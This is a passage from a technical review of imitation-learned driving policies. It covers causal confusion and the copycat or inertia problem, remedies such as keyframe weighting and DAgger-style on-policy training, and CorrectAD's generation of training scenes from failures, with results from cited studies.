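In the recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so low speed and a closed throttle occur together. The network learns not to accelerate at low speed, even though the red light causes both the low speed and the closed throttle. When the light turns green, the speed is still zero, so the network keeps the throttle closed and the car stays stopped indefinitely.

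This is a case of causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed that it can make a policy with more information perform worse than one with less. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It does well on recordings, because the light is on in almost every frame of braking, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. If engineers mask the dashboard, the network has to rely on the road. More recordings don't help, since the light comes on in those too.

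*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) described a closely related mistake, the copycat problem. A network that sees several past frames can work out what the expert just did and repeat it. In six simulated robot tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict from previous actions than the expert's were. Some imitators never moved from their resting position.

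Copying can also cause collisions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moving car that brakes late for a pedestrian, or not at all, because it keeps doing what it did before. Stalling and late braking may therefore have the same cause, and engineers who test a fix only at traffic lights would not find out whether it also prevents late braking.

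A short calculation shows why training favours the copycat. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), $\epsilon$ is the fraction of frames in which the expert's action changes in a way that earlier actions do not predict. If copying costs an error of 1 in those frames and 0 in all others, its average loss is $\epsilon$. A policy that drives well doesn't match the recordings perfectly either, and has some average loss $L_{\text{good}}$. Training prefers the copycat to this policy whenever

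$$L_{\text{good}} > \epsilon.$$

Suppose a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and records ten frames a second. The driver's action changes once in those 300 frames, so the copycat, which repeats the previous action, is wrong once. A network that relies on the light but misjudges its colour in 1% of frames is wrong three times. The copycat has the lower loss, although it would never leave the light. Ten times as many recordings of these waits would multiply both counts by ten, so the copycat would still have the lower loss.

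### What more data did

Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on 10 hours of driving and then on 100. On empty streets in the unfamiliar town and in new weather, the share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%, and the success rate fell from 91% to 55%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%. Red lights and traffic jams can also cause timeouts, but the failures they attributed to inertia increased with more data too.

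In the training town with familiar weather, timeouts on empty streets rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%, so a test there would hardly have revealed the problem. In the unfamiliar town with familiar weather, they fell from 13% to 8%. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the additional hours brought much more of the most common behaviour but too little variety. Nobody had selected recordings of cars setting off, so the extra data wasn't a targeted fix.

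The outcome also depends on chance. Two of their networks were trained on identical data but with different random seeds. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no danger.

### Predicting speed as an extra task

Codevilla and colleagues' own remedy was to train the network to estimate the car's current speed from the image as well as choose the controls. Both tasks use the same image-processing layers, so those layers have to learn visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead, curves and traffic lights. This was meant to make the controls depend less on the speed reading.

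In the unfamiliar town and weather, the extra task raised the success rate on empty streets from 66% to 90%. It raised the rate from 13% to 24% in dense traffic but barely changed it in regular traffic. Cars still got stuck, though. The network that timed out in 42% of drives after 100 hours of training already had the extra task.

The remedy may also have made the car too willing to move. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) attribute a high collision rate in Codevilla's network to overcompensation for inertia. In regular traffic and new weather, it hit other vehicles in 17% of drives, compared with 3% for their own network. This is weak evidence that the remedy shifted failures, because the two networks differ in several other ways and Codevilla's had fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians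 in dense traffic and new weather.

### Withholding speed or past frames

If the network relies on the wrong input, engineers can remove that input. In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained several versions of a policy three times each and compared them in NoCrash's dense traffic. All versions that received the speed reading were also trained on Codevilla's extra task.

| What the network sees | Success with speed reading | Success without speed reading |
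|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and past images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Current and past images, rare moments weighted more heavily | 43.4% | 36.8% |

With the speed reading, the policy drove worse when it also had past images, as expected from the copycat problem. But the input that makes the shortcut possible also carries information the network needs. When the speed reading was removed along with the past images, the network had only a single image, from which it could hardly tell how fast it was going, and it succeeded in only 9% of drives.

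*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) found that removing the speed reading had the opposite effect from the one Wen found. Its network takes one set of camera and laser-scanner readings and outputs a series of future positions, which a conventional controller turns into throttle and steering. On long routes in dense traffic, it completed 78% of the distance without the speed reading and 64% with it. The results may differ from Wen's because the separate controller handles acceleration and braking.

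TransFuser's cars still got stuck, although the network received neither speed nor past frames. Chitta and colleagues conclude that something other than the speed input contributes to the problem, possibly the imbalance in the training data. This report classes the result as recurrence, because removing one clue reduced the failure but it came back without that clue.

Some researchers keep the past frames and try to remove only the harmful information. Wen and colleagues (2020) train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this except where the information also helps predict the next action. In dense CARLA traffic, with the speed reading, this raised success only from 33.0% to 35.7%, well within the variation between runs. Chuang and colleagues instead train a separate branch on past frames to predict how the action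 will change. Repeating the last action does not help with that task. They report better results in CARLA than earlier methods.

### Changing what training rewards

The remedy in the third row of the table targets the inequality above. Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict the next action from past actions, without images. Where it predicts badly, the expert has probably reacted to something new, such as a green light, so they give those frames more weight when they train the driving policy. In the 300-frame example, if the moment of departure had ten times the usual weight, the copycat's error would be 10 units. The error of the network that uses the light would be 3, provided it predicts that moment correctly.

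The weighted policy made smaller errors at these moments and slightly larger ones elsewhere. With the speed reading, its overall error on recordings rose a little, but it drove much better than the unweighted policy with the same inputs. Open-loop testing would again have favoured the wrong version. Even so, the weighted policy with the speed reading only matched the policy that saw a single image. When Wen and colleagues set the weight too high, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. They also warn that the method could magnify labelling errors, because a mislabelled frame looks just like a sudden reaction.

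Cultrera and colleagues gave the network the reason for each stop. The simulator records whether the expert is stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. Their network first predicts these three signals and then chooses the controls with the help of that prediction. In the training town and familiar weather, inertia failures on empty streets fell from 17% of drives to 1%, compared with a simpler version without this first stage. In dense traffic they fell from 16% to 6%. In new weather, timeouts on empty streets fell from 20% to 4%. (Cultrera and colleagues also give inertia rates of 40% and 8% for those drives, but 40% can't be a share of all drives, since the simpler version completed 72% of them.)

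In dense traffic, collisions with vehicles also fell, from 33% of drives to 11%. Collisions with pedestrians rose slightly, from 16% to 18%, and collisions with other objects rose from 5% to 15%. A drive that ends at a traffic light can't end in a later crash, so some of the new collisions may be failures that stalling had previously prevented.

Cultrera and colleagues then examined 50 drives in which the car still got stuck at traffic lights. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the part of the image that the network relied on most looked like training images of red lights. In another 18% it looked like a pedestrian crossing. The network may have detected a red light that wasn't there, in which case weakening the link between low speed and a closed throttle wouldn't help. These cases are a variant of the original failure that the fix left untouched if that failure is defined as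 not leaving at a green light, but they are a separate failure if it is defined as staying stopped because the car is already stopped.

### Making the car creep forward

TransFuser's creep rule acts through the controller and doesn't change the network. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a red light should last, the controller sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. As the car creeps forward, its view changes, and the network may start driving again. A safety check cancels the movement if the laser scanner detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car.

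| TransFuser version | Route completed | Infraction score (1 = no infractions) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed reading, no creeping | 78% | 0.63 | 46 |
| No speed reading, creeping | 92% | 0.62 | 57 |
| Speed reading, no creeping | 64% | 0.65 | 37 |
| Speed reading, creeping | 86% | 0.52 | 45 |

Without the speed reading, the rule produced a large gain and left the infraction score almost unchanged. With the reading, the car got about a third further, but its infraction score fell from 0.65 to 0.52. At the same rate of infractions, the extra distance would have lowered the score only to about 0.56. The rest of the drop may be noise, since Chitta and colleagues found that results varied widely between repeated tests of the same network.

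The rule lets a stuck car continue, but only after nearly a minute. It would be a poor remedy on a busy road, where other drivers would have to wait behind the car. It also does not help a car that copies its last action and fails to brake.

Chitta and colleagues also tried applying the safety check, which was meant to prevent collisions, all the time rather than only while the car was creeping. For a single TransFuser network, this raised the driving score from 43 to 49 on the routes they had used to tune the size of the rectangle. On 100 secret, held-out routes, the score fell from 51 to 42. The car committed fewer infractions there but completed only 59% of the distance instead of 74%.

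Choosing training data to prevent collisions can have the same effect. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) tested a method that added scenes in which the policy was uncertain. Many of these scenes called for braking, and the retrained policy braked too much and often ran out of time. The failures shifted towards needless stopping, although the cause differs from that of the original inertia problem.

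### Shortcuts that made the car drive better

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found two other shortcuts in CARLA policies, both of which had been helping the cars. They tested each change on routes in two towns kept out of training and averaged the results over three training runs, each tested three times.

One shortcut involved steering. Many CARLA policies receive target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Policies trained only on recordings should drift out of their lane as small errors build up, but these kept returning to it. When Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of the lane, the planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The network had learned to head for these points because the expert always drives through them, and doing so corrected the steering errors made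 since the previous point.

To measure the effect, they replaced the target points with plain commands such as "turn right". Route completion fell from 84% to 56%, and the car strayed far from its route 0.86 times per kilometre instead of never. But when the next target point lay beyond a bend, the same shortcut made the car cut the corner and drive into the opposite lane.

The network's map of the road was usually accurate in these cases, but the network averaged its features over the whole scene before planning the path, which discarded much of the information about where things were. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism that preserves positions. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and route completion rose to 93%. They then added training images taken from shifted and rotated camera positions, which teach a car to return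 to its lane, and these collisions fell to 0.10 per kilometre. Both changes improved steering while keeping the useful target points.

The other shortcut concerned speed. A policy like TransFuser predicts where the car will be at fixed times, so the spacing of the positions determines its speed. At an intersection, the expert might stop or drive on, but the network can output only one set of positions, so it tends to predict a speed between the two. The expert in these experiments used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), while the network produced every speed in between.

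Jaeger and colleagues separated the two decisions. One part of their revised network predicts the path without any timing, and another assigns a probability to each of the four speeds. They tested two ways of choosing a speed from these probabilities. If the network gives 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the controller can take the more likely speed, 29 km/h, or the weighted average, about 17 km/h.

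| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at fixed times | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path and most likely speed | 40 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path and weighted average speed | 50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Choosing the most likely speed removed the blur, but collisions with vehicles rose by almost 80%. The blurred plan had made the car slow down when it was uncertain what would happen next. Because Jaeger and colleagues compared versions under controlled conditions, this is strong evidence that the fix shifted failures. Deliberately averaging the speeds prevented most of the extra collisions while keeping the better steering.

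Their results also complicate Codevilla's finding about data. When they tripled the number of training frames by repeating the same routes in different traffic, route completion rose from 92% to 98%. More recordings don't necessarily make a policy stall, especially if they contain new traffic situations.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Image classifiers also rely on shortcuts, such as a background or watermark that happens to accompany a certain label. In 2023, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *ContinualDrive*, reported that suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. They called this the Whac-A-Mole effect, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes it to fixing only some of the shortcuts in the data. However, *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, and treats their interaction as an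 open question.

Something similar could easily happen in driving. A waiting car has zero speed, a nearly unchanging view, often a stationary vehicle ahead, and perhaps a red light. If engineers remove the speed reading, the other clues still predict that the car will stay put. TransFuser's stuck cars fit this account, but they don't show that the network relied *more* on those clues than before. To show that, researchers would have to measure the network's response to each clue before and after the fix, for example by testing it on altered scenes. Jaeger's extra collisions aren't an example of the effect either, because they came from losing a useful habit.

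The Whac-A-Mole result is therefore a reason to look for replacement shortcuts after a fix, but not evidence that every driving fix creates one. Testing only for the old shortcut won't find them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes standard evaluations for mainly checking whether a model avoids known shortcuts.

### Recent work and the remaining cause

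Researchers were still developing tests for the copycat problem in 2025, when *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* introduced a new closed-loop simulator and benchmark, along with a policy that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. Openpilot has had a related fault, in which its plan gradually slows towards a stop.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small network that drove for hours without a collision or human help, apparently avoiding the problem even though it received the car's speed and five successive frames, inputs that encourage copying. But it was alone on the road, and the expert braked in only 2% of the training examples. With so few stops, the network had little opportunity to learn that a stationary car stays stationary, and little need to restart.

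*Beyond Planning* (2026) still treats stationary cars as a special case. A slight press of the pedal may not move a stationary car, so its motion doesn't show exactly what the expert commanded. The training method therefore also compares the network's commands directly with the expert's. It penalises errors more heavily in braking situations too, because an ordinary loss leads the network to compromise between stopping and driving on, which makes the car brake late. It remains unclear how often current policies fail to restart.

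The remedies closest to the cause change what the network gains by copying. Weighting rare moments increases the penalty for a missed departure, and labelling the reason for a stop directs the network to the light, the pedestrian or the car ahead. Speed prediction works partly this way, but it doesn't make departures less rare in the data. Withholding speed or past frames removes one clue, but the network still gains by finding another. The creep rule treats only the symptom. Cultrera's labels have the best figures, but the inertia counts all come from the town where the network trained. In the unfamiliar town and weather, overall success on empty streets rose from 62% to 84%, but there is no breakdown of how many remaining failures were cars that never set off again.

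## Training the policy on its own mistakes

The fixes for the stalled car each targeted one bad habit, but many failures of imitation-trained policies also share a more general cause. Once such a policy drives by itself, it reaches positions that the expert never did, and its training data contain no correct action for them. Engineers can collect data from the policy's own driving (on-policy data) and retrain the policy on it. In principle, this could prevent failures that nobody has recorded yet.

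### How small errors compound

If a policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the car is now somewhere the expert rarely drove. The policy's next action is therefore less reliable than its last, and the car may drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much such errors can worsen the policy's performance, building on an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell.

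Let a drive consist of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives. Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square comes from adding up the consequences of early mistakes. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$. After a mistake, it may be in an unfamiliar state, where low error on the expert's states doesn't guarantee low error, so it may incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding $t\epsilon$ over all $T$ steps gives roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$, which is within the bound.

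At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 decisions. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the bound on the extra cost is $200^2 \times 0.0001 = 4$. For a drive ten times as long, it is 400. This is a worst case, and the extra cost is far lower for a car that drifts a little and recovers. But Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the length.

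Compounding errors help explain why policies with low open-loop error can still drive badly. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors compounded when one such policy drove in reconstructed street scenes, and that planning more often did not necessarily help.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), needs an expert that can give the right action for any state, including states the expert would never have reached.

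1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, drive with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, in which the expert has control a fraction $\beta_i$ of the time and the current policy has it otherwise.
3. For every state $s$ that the car reached, ask the expert for the right action and record the pair $(s, \pi^*(s))$.
4. Add these pairs to $D$ and train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$.
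5. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In the simplest version, the expert drives in the first round and the policy drives in all later ones. If the policy steers towards the kerb, the new training example contains the expert's correction, not the policy's mistake.

The better bound rests on two changes. The error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to the states that the policy itself visits, and a new constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The policy makes about $T\epsilon$ mistakes, each costing at most $u$, so

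$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If a mistake adds at most 5 to the total penalty, the bound for the 20-second drive falls from 4 to 0.1, and the bound for a drive ten times as long is only ten times as large.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of DAgger rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies this bound up to a constant. The bound now uses $\epsilon_N$ instead of $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on the states from all rounds. The proof assumes unlimited driving in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Even under these assumptions, some rounds can make the policy worse. The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the environment in which the policy collected its data, such as to another town.

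The constant $u$ matters most for safety. It is small when a car drifts in its lane, because the car can recover within seconds. But a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian can't undo the collision. Prakash, Behl and colleagues note in *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* that $u$ can then be as large as the number of steps in the drive, which makes the bound quadratic again. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker for collisions than for drifting.

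Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two computer games. In a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space, a policy trained on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. But they trained and tested it on the same track. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back. With DAgger, the policy learned to get free, and could also do so on randomly generated stages.

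### Repeated fixes in one simulated town

Prakash and colleagues tested in 2020 whether such gains hold in a new town and new weather. They trained Codevilla's network on 10 hours of expert driving in one CARLA town under four weather conditions, then ran up to three rounds of on-policy training there. They tested it in dense traffic in that town and a second one, using the four training weather conditions and ten new ones in each.

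Plain DAgger added two hours of the policy's own driving each round. Prakash and colleagues suspected that most of this was ordinary lane-keeping, so they also tried adding only critical states, the moments when the policy's braking differed most from the expert's. To find them, they let the policy drive for about 15 hours a round. This yielded about two hours of data in the first round and less as the policy improved.

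Their last change was a replay buffer fixed at 10 hours of data. New critical states replaced randomly chosen expert recordings, so critical states made up a growing share of the buffer.

| Training method | Success in training conditions, rounds 1, 2, 3 | Success in new weather, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46%, 46%, 36% | 41%, 39%, 38% |
| Critical states | 47%, 50%, 57% | 25%, 47%, 27% |
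| Critical states and replay buffer | 47%, 60%, 58% | 26%, 47%, 54% |
| The same, starting from expert data with steering disturbances | 47%, 63%, 63% | 31%, 48%, 60% |

The second row is direct evidence of overfitting. In the third round, success rose from 50% to 57% in the training conditions but fell from 47% to 27% in new weather on the same streets. Anyone testing only in the training conditions would have chosen the worse version. Adding a replay buffer prevented the drop. Some of the third-round change may be chance, since results from five training runs of a DAgger variant in the other town had a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points.

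With the buffer and the disturbed expert data, the success rate rose from 45% to 62% in the training conditions and from 23% to 34% in the new town. In the new town with new weather, it fell from 26% to 25%, but that comparison depends on the training run. Averaged over five runs, the success rate there rose from 14.6% to 27.0%.

The kind of failure also changed. In the new town and weather, the corrected policy hit cars and pedestrians far less often but ran out of time more often. This apparent displacement results partly from the benchmark, which allows only the time needed to cover the route at 5 km/h, with no extra time for red lights or traffic jams. When Prakash and colleagues let the expert ignore traffic lights, its success rate rose even though it crashed more.

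Results for individual weather conditions show more clearly where the correction stopped working. In moderate rain at sunset, which was absent from training, an ensemble of the corrected policies completed 14 of 25 drives in the training town, compared with 3 for the original policy. Neither completed any in the new town. Prakash and colleagues attribute the failures there to glare, shadows and reflections in puddles, but the ensemble completed more than half of its drives in the same weather in the training town. In two other sunset conditions in the new town, successes fell from 7 to 3 and from 9 to 5 after correction.

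### Correcting openpilot in reconstructed scenes

In November 2026 Gao and colleagues applied the DAgger loop to a policy called Lao Siji, starting from the openpilot production model that people already use on the road. They trained it in AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, which reconstructs real drives in three dimensions so that the camera view changes when the car leaves the recorded path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

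Gao and colleagues froze the part of the network that processes images, trained about 5% of the parameters, and added inputs for the route and the car's own motion. They trained a first policy only on human recordings, then ran five rounds. In each round, they retrained the network from the released weights on all the data collected so far and let it drive once through the scenes. One round used 1,031 scenes from the nuPlan dataset, and four used 719 scenes from an Nvidia dataset.

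For the Nvidia scenes, the training data include only the states before the first infraction, meaning an at-fault collision, leaving the road, or straying at least 4 metres from the route. The benchmark gives a drive zero for any of these, so later events can't change its score. The policy therefore trains on the moments before a mistake but never on what to do after one, such as staying put after hitting somebody.

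In three of the rounds, a program with access to the map supplied a self-correction target for each usable state. It computed a smooth path back to the middle of the route, shifted sideways by up to half a metre to match where the human had driven. The path had to rejoin the route within 2 to 3 seconds without a sharp swerve. The program gave no target if the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if the path would pass closer to an obstacle than the human had. *Learning from Mistakes* uses a planner and also keeps only states that still allow a workable correction.

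The targets could speed the car up but not slow it down, because openpilot's plan tends to slow gradually towards a stop in closed-loop driving. Braking still depended on openpilot's estimate of the car in front and a hand-written rule.

The other two rounds used clearance penalties instead of a target path. The network incurred a penalty whenever the planned outline of the car came within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another road user. Gao and colleagues let this penalty move the plan only sideways. Otherwise the network could have reduced the penalty by planning a shorter path, and would have learned to drive too slowly.

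Gao and colleagues applied the clearance penalties to the self-correction samples too, but left out penalties for entering the wrong lane. The target path copies the human driver's sideways position, so it sometimes crosses a lane line. A lane penalty would then push the plan away from the target path, and they say this would have left the policy too rigid. They used lane penalties only in the nuPlan round, because it had no target path.

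| Result in 433 scenes kept out of training | Shipped openpilot | After human recordings | After on-policy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (0 to 1) | 0.377 | 0.766 | 0.907 |
| Scenes with a score of zero | 247 | 91 | 35 |
| Zero for leaving the road or route | 132 | 56 | 16 |
| Zero for an at-fault front collision | 38 | 15 | 15 |
| Zero for other reasons | 77 | 20 | 4 |

The middle column is the fairer starting point because the shipped model had no way to follow a route through a turn. Compared with that baseline, the on-policy rounds removed most of the remaining steering failures. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds, and Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain from the last. When they left the self-correction samples out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117. With the network's raw plan, without the hand-written speed rules, the score still rose from 0.466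 to 0.785, so those rules don't explain the improvement.

Gao and colleagues used these 433 scenes to choose their method and report no score for the training scenes, so readers can't calculate how much performance drops outside training. Their entry came third in a challenge with private test scenes. The best evidence of transfer comes from HUGSIM, a separate simulator with 436 scenarios that they didn't use for training or selection. The model's score there rose from 0.182 for the shipped version to 0.460, and average route completion rose from 22% to 54%. On Odyssey, a benchmark of longer routes, the score rose from 11.2 to 49.4, but 68 of the 100 routes share recordings with the nuPlan round.

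Two HUGSIM scores fell, collision avoidance from 0.819 to 0.771 and keeping a safe time to collision from 0.792 to 0.724. The shipped model often stalled, and a car is less likely to collide when it is stopped. The collision score's shortfall from 1 grew by about a quarter while the car completed two and a half times as much of its routes, so the extra driving could account for the whole increase.

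The 15 front collisions are harder to dismiss. Across three training runs there were 44 front collisions, many with crossing traffic. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Gao and colleagues suspect that the rules that keep the car from dawdling are partly responsible, but they did not test removing them. If they are right, the fix for stalling contributes to some front collisions, even though the total number of front collisions did not rise.

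### Reinforcement learning and other teachers

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher by reinforcement learning instead of writing it by hand. The teacher receives a map and the outlines of other road users, and is rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions and leaving the road. It can train on a huge scale because its simulator draws no images. A camera-based policy then drives in AlpaSim, and the teacher drives on from each state the policy reaches to produce the target path.

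They tested this on a recent version of TransFuser and on VaVAM, a policy built on a video model. As a control, they trained both policies further on human recordings of the same 1,669 training scenes.

| Mean score out of 100 | Before | After human recordings | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 441 held-out scenes | 26.5 | 12.8 | 41.8 |
| VaVAM, 441 held-out scenes | 3.9 | 25.2 | 37.1 |
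| TransFuser, private test scenes | 25.1 | – | 32.2 |
| VaVAM, private test scenes | 6.7 | – | 35.8 |

Both kinds of training used the same scenes, so the choice of scenes can't explain their different results. Training TransFuser on the recordings cut its average error in predicting the human's path from 4.34 to 0.60 metres but halved its driving score. Training it on states it reached in its own driving raised the score, though by about half as much on the private scenes.

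TransFuser's at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4% of held-out scenes. Da Col and colleagues point out that the car also drove further, and the distance between collisions stayed about the same. Each test drive effectively ends at the first infraction, so a car that used to leave the road early now drives long enough to hit something. By that account, the policy was already prone to these collisions.

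Some of VaVAM's failures had a different cause. It doesn't receive the car's speed. At highway speed it planned paths that were too slow, and the controller turned them into swerves. Limiting combined braking and steering in the controller raised the score from 37.1 to 50.6 without retraining.

Da Col and colleagues compared their method, learning from the teacher, with direct reinforcement learning only for planners that receive lists of objects, because rendering images for so many drives would take too much computation. On 10,000 test scenes, reinforcement learning raised the score from 68.2 to 93.9, and learning from the teacher raised it to 93.0. Reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million practice drives to come within 5% of the teacher's score, while learning from the teacher needed 6,800. Both methods made sideways jerkiness less like that of human drivers, and reinforcement learning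 had the larger effect.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) concentrated on collisions, which made up nearly 80% of the failures they analysed in SimLingo, a camera-based policy for CARLA. The expert took over after an infraction or just before the last moment at which it could still prevent a crash. They also calculated what the policy should have done in the seconds before an infraction. In about 30% of the states before an infraction, an ordinary expert's plan would still have led to a collision, so they let the expert swerve as well as brake. They also hid from it any road user that the policy's camera could not see.

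On Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 67.3% to 73.5%, while the score for emergency braking fell from 88.3% to 85.0% and the score for giving way fell from 53.3% to 50.0%. The first figure in each pair is for the original SimLingo, but Zhong and colleagues started from a version with a different language model, so the small losses may be unrelated to the corrections.

Zhong and colleagues also used Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenarios with altered ones. In the familiar scenarios, success hardly changed, from 79.3% to 80.0%, but the driving score fell from 82.6 to 80.2. In the altered scenarios, success rose from 55% to 66%. However, a combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7 in one group of altered scenarios, which includes passable obstacles and construction sites. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the policy had become too cautious near oddly placed construction equipment.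 If they are right, this is a case of displacement.

### Whether general corrections transfer better

None of these experiments applies equal amounts of general and incident-based correction to one policy and then tests both on new variants of the incidents. Prakash and colleagues come closest. In their experiments, plain DAgger, which adds whatever states the policy reaches, did not improve with further rounds, even in the training conditions. They also compared two narrower selections, one covering all intersections and turns, the other covering moments with large braking errors. Both started from a policy with 36% success in the training conditions and 40% in new weather.

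Selecting by place raised these figures to 55% and 51%, and selecting by braking error raised them to 50% and 57%. Correcting a type of error transferred somewhat better to new weather than correcting a type of location. Neither helped much when the town and weather were both new, where the starting figure of 24% changed to 23% with selection by place and 26% with selection by braking error.

The steering corrections in Lao Siji transferred much further, to another simulator and other streets. One reason may be that a drifting car should do nearly the same thing everywhere, which is to return smoothly to its lane, and a program can calculate that path from the map. The variety of the training data could matter just as much. Gao and colleagues used about 1,750 real scenes and an image network pretrained on a large amount of real driving data, while Prakash and colleagues trained their policy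 in one simulated town.

Braking depends more on recognising what is ahead. Zhong and colleagues' policy learned to stop for a vehicle blocking the whole road, a scenario missing from its training routes, and succeeded in 80% of those tests. When a wall blocked the road instead, it succeeded in only 20%, and in one of the failures it did not brake hard enough and hit the wall. Both scenarios require the car to stop for an obstacle across its path, so the failure recurred with an obstacle that the corrections had not covered.

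## Generating new training scenes from recorded failures

On-policy training needs a simulator in which the policy can make its own mistakes. Engineers who only have recordings can instead take a scene that the policy gets wrong and find or generate others like it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *CorrectAD* that companies usually have product managers study failure reports and ask a data team to collect and label similar scenes, which often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. Their system, developed partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, automates the whole process.

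### How CorrectAD turns a failure into training data

Ma and colleagues record a failure when a policy's planned path for the next few seconds would bring the car too close to a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier. They look for these failures in the training set and then repeat four steps.

1. GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, receives the six camera views with the planned path drawn on them. It decides whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the failure, and describes the cause.
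2. A language model turns this description into a request for data, such as "dimly lit scenarios with blurry or unclear road markings".
3. The system searches the training set for scenes that fit the request. From each one it takes a caption and a layout, which consists of the road lines and 3D boxes around the other road users.
4. A video generator called DriveSora produces new video for all six cameras to match the caption and layout. The policy then trains further on the old and new data together.

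The new video needs no labeling because the layout already gives the position of every road user. But the layouts come from existing training scenes, so the generator mainly changes how a street looks, not how traffic moves. Video generators also have few dangerous situations to learn from. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that almost all interactions in driving recordings ended safely.

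The first step is the hardest to check. Experts annotated 27 failures, and GPT-4o agreed with them on the broad category in 87 to 93% of cases, but they could both be wrong about the cause. In one rainy scene, both blamed a slippery road, although a car cannot skid in an open-loop test. Rain may have made the camera images harder to interpret, so generated rainy scenes could still help.

### What CorrectAD corrected

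Ma and colleagues report that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving, and 49.8% on a much larger in-house dataset. They also report that collision rates fell by 39% and 27%, respectively. Both sets of figures need careful interpretation.

The 39% refers to UniAD, an end-to-end policy whose average collision rate on the nuScenes validation scenes fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. The rate for another policy, VAD, fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. The paper gives no collision rates for the in-house dataset. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths on that dataset fell from 0.85 to 0.62 metres, a reduction of 27%, so the second figure seems to describe path error rather than collisions.

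The researchers trained UniAD on several kinds of additional data to find out which part of the system mattered. One comparison used AIDE, which retrieves existing scenes containing the kinds of object the policy had misidentified.

| Data added to UniAD's training | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Random training scenes, repeated | 1.09 m | 0.35% |
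| Generated scenes, without failure analysis | 1.06 m | 0.31% |
| Existing scenes, retrieved by AIDE | 1.02 m | 0.28% |
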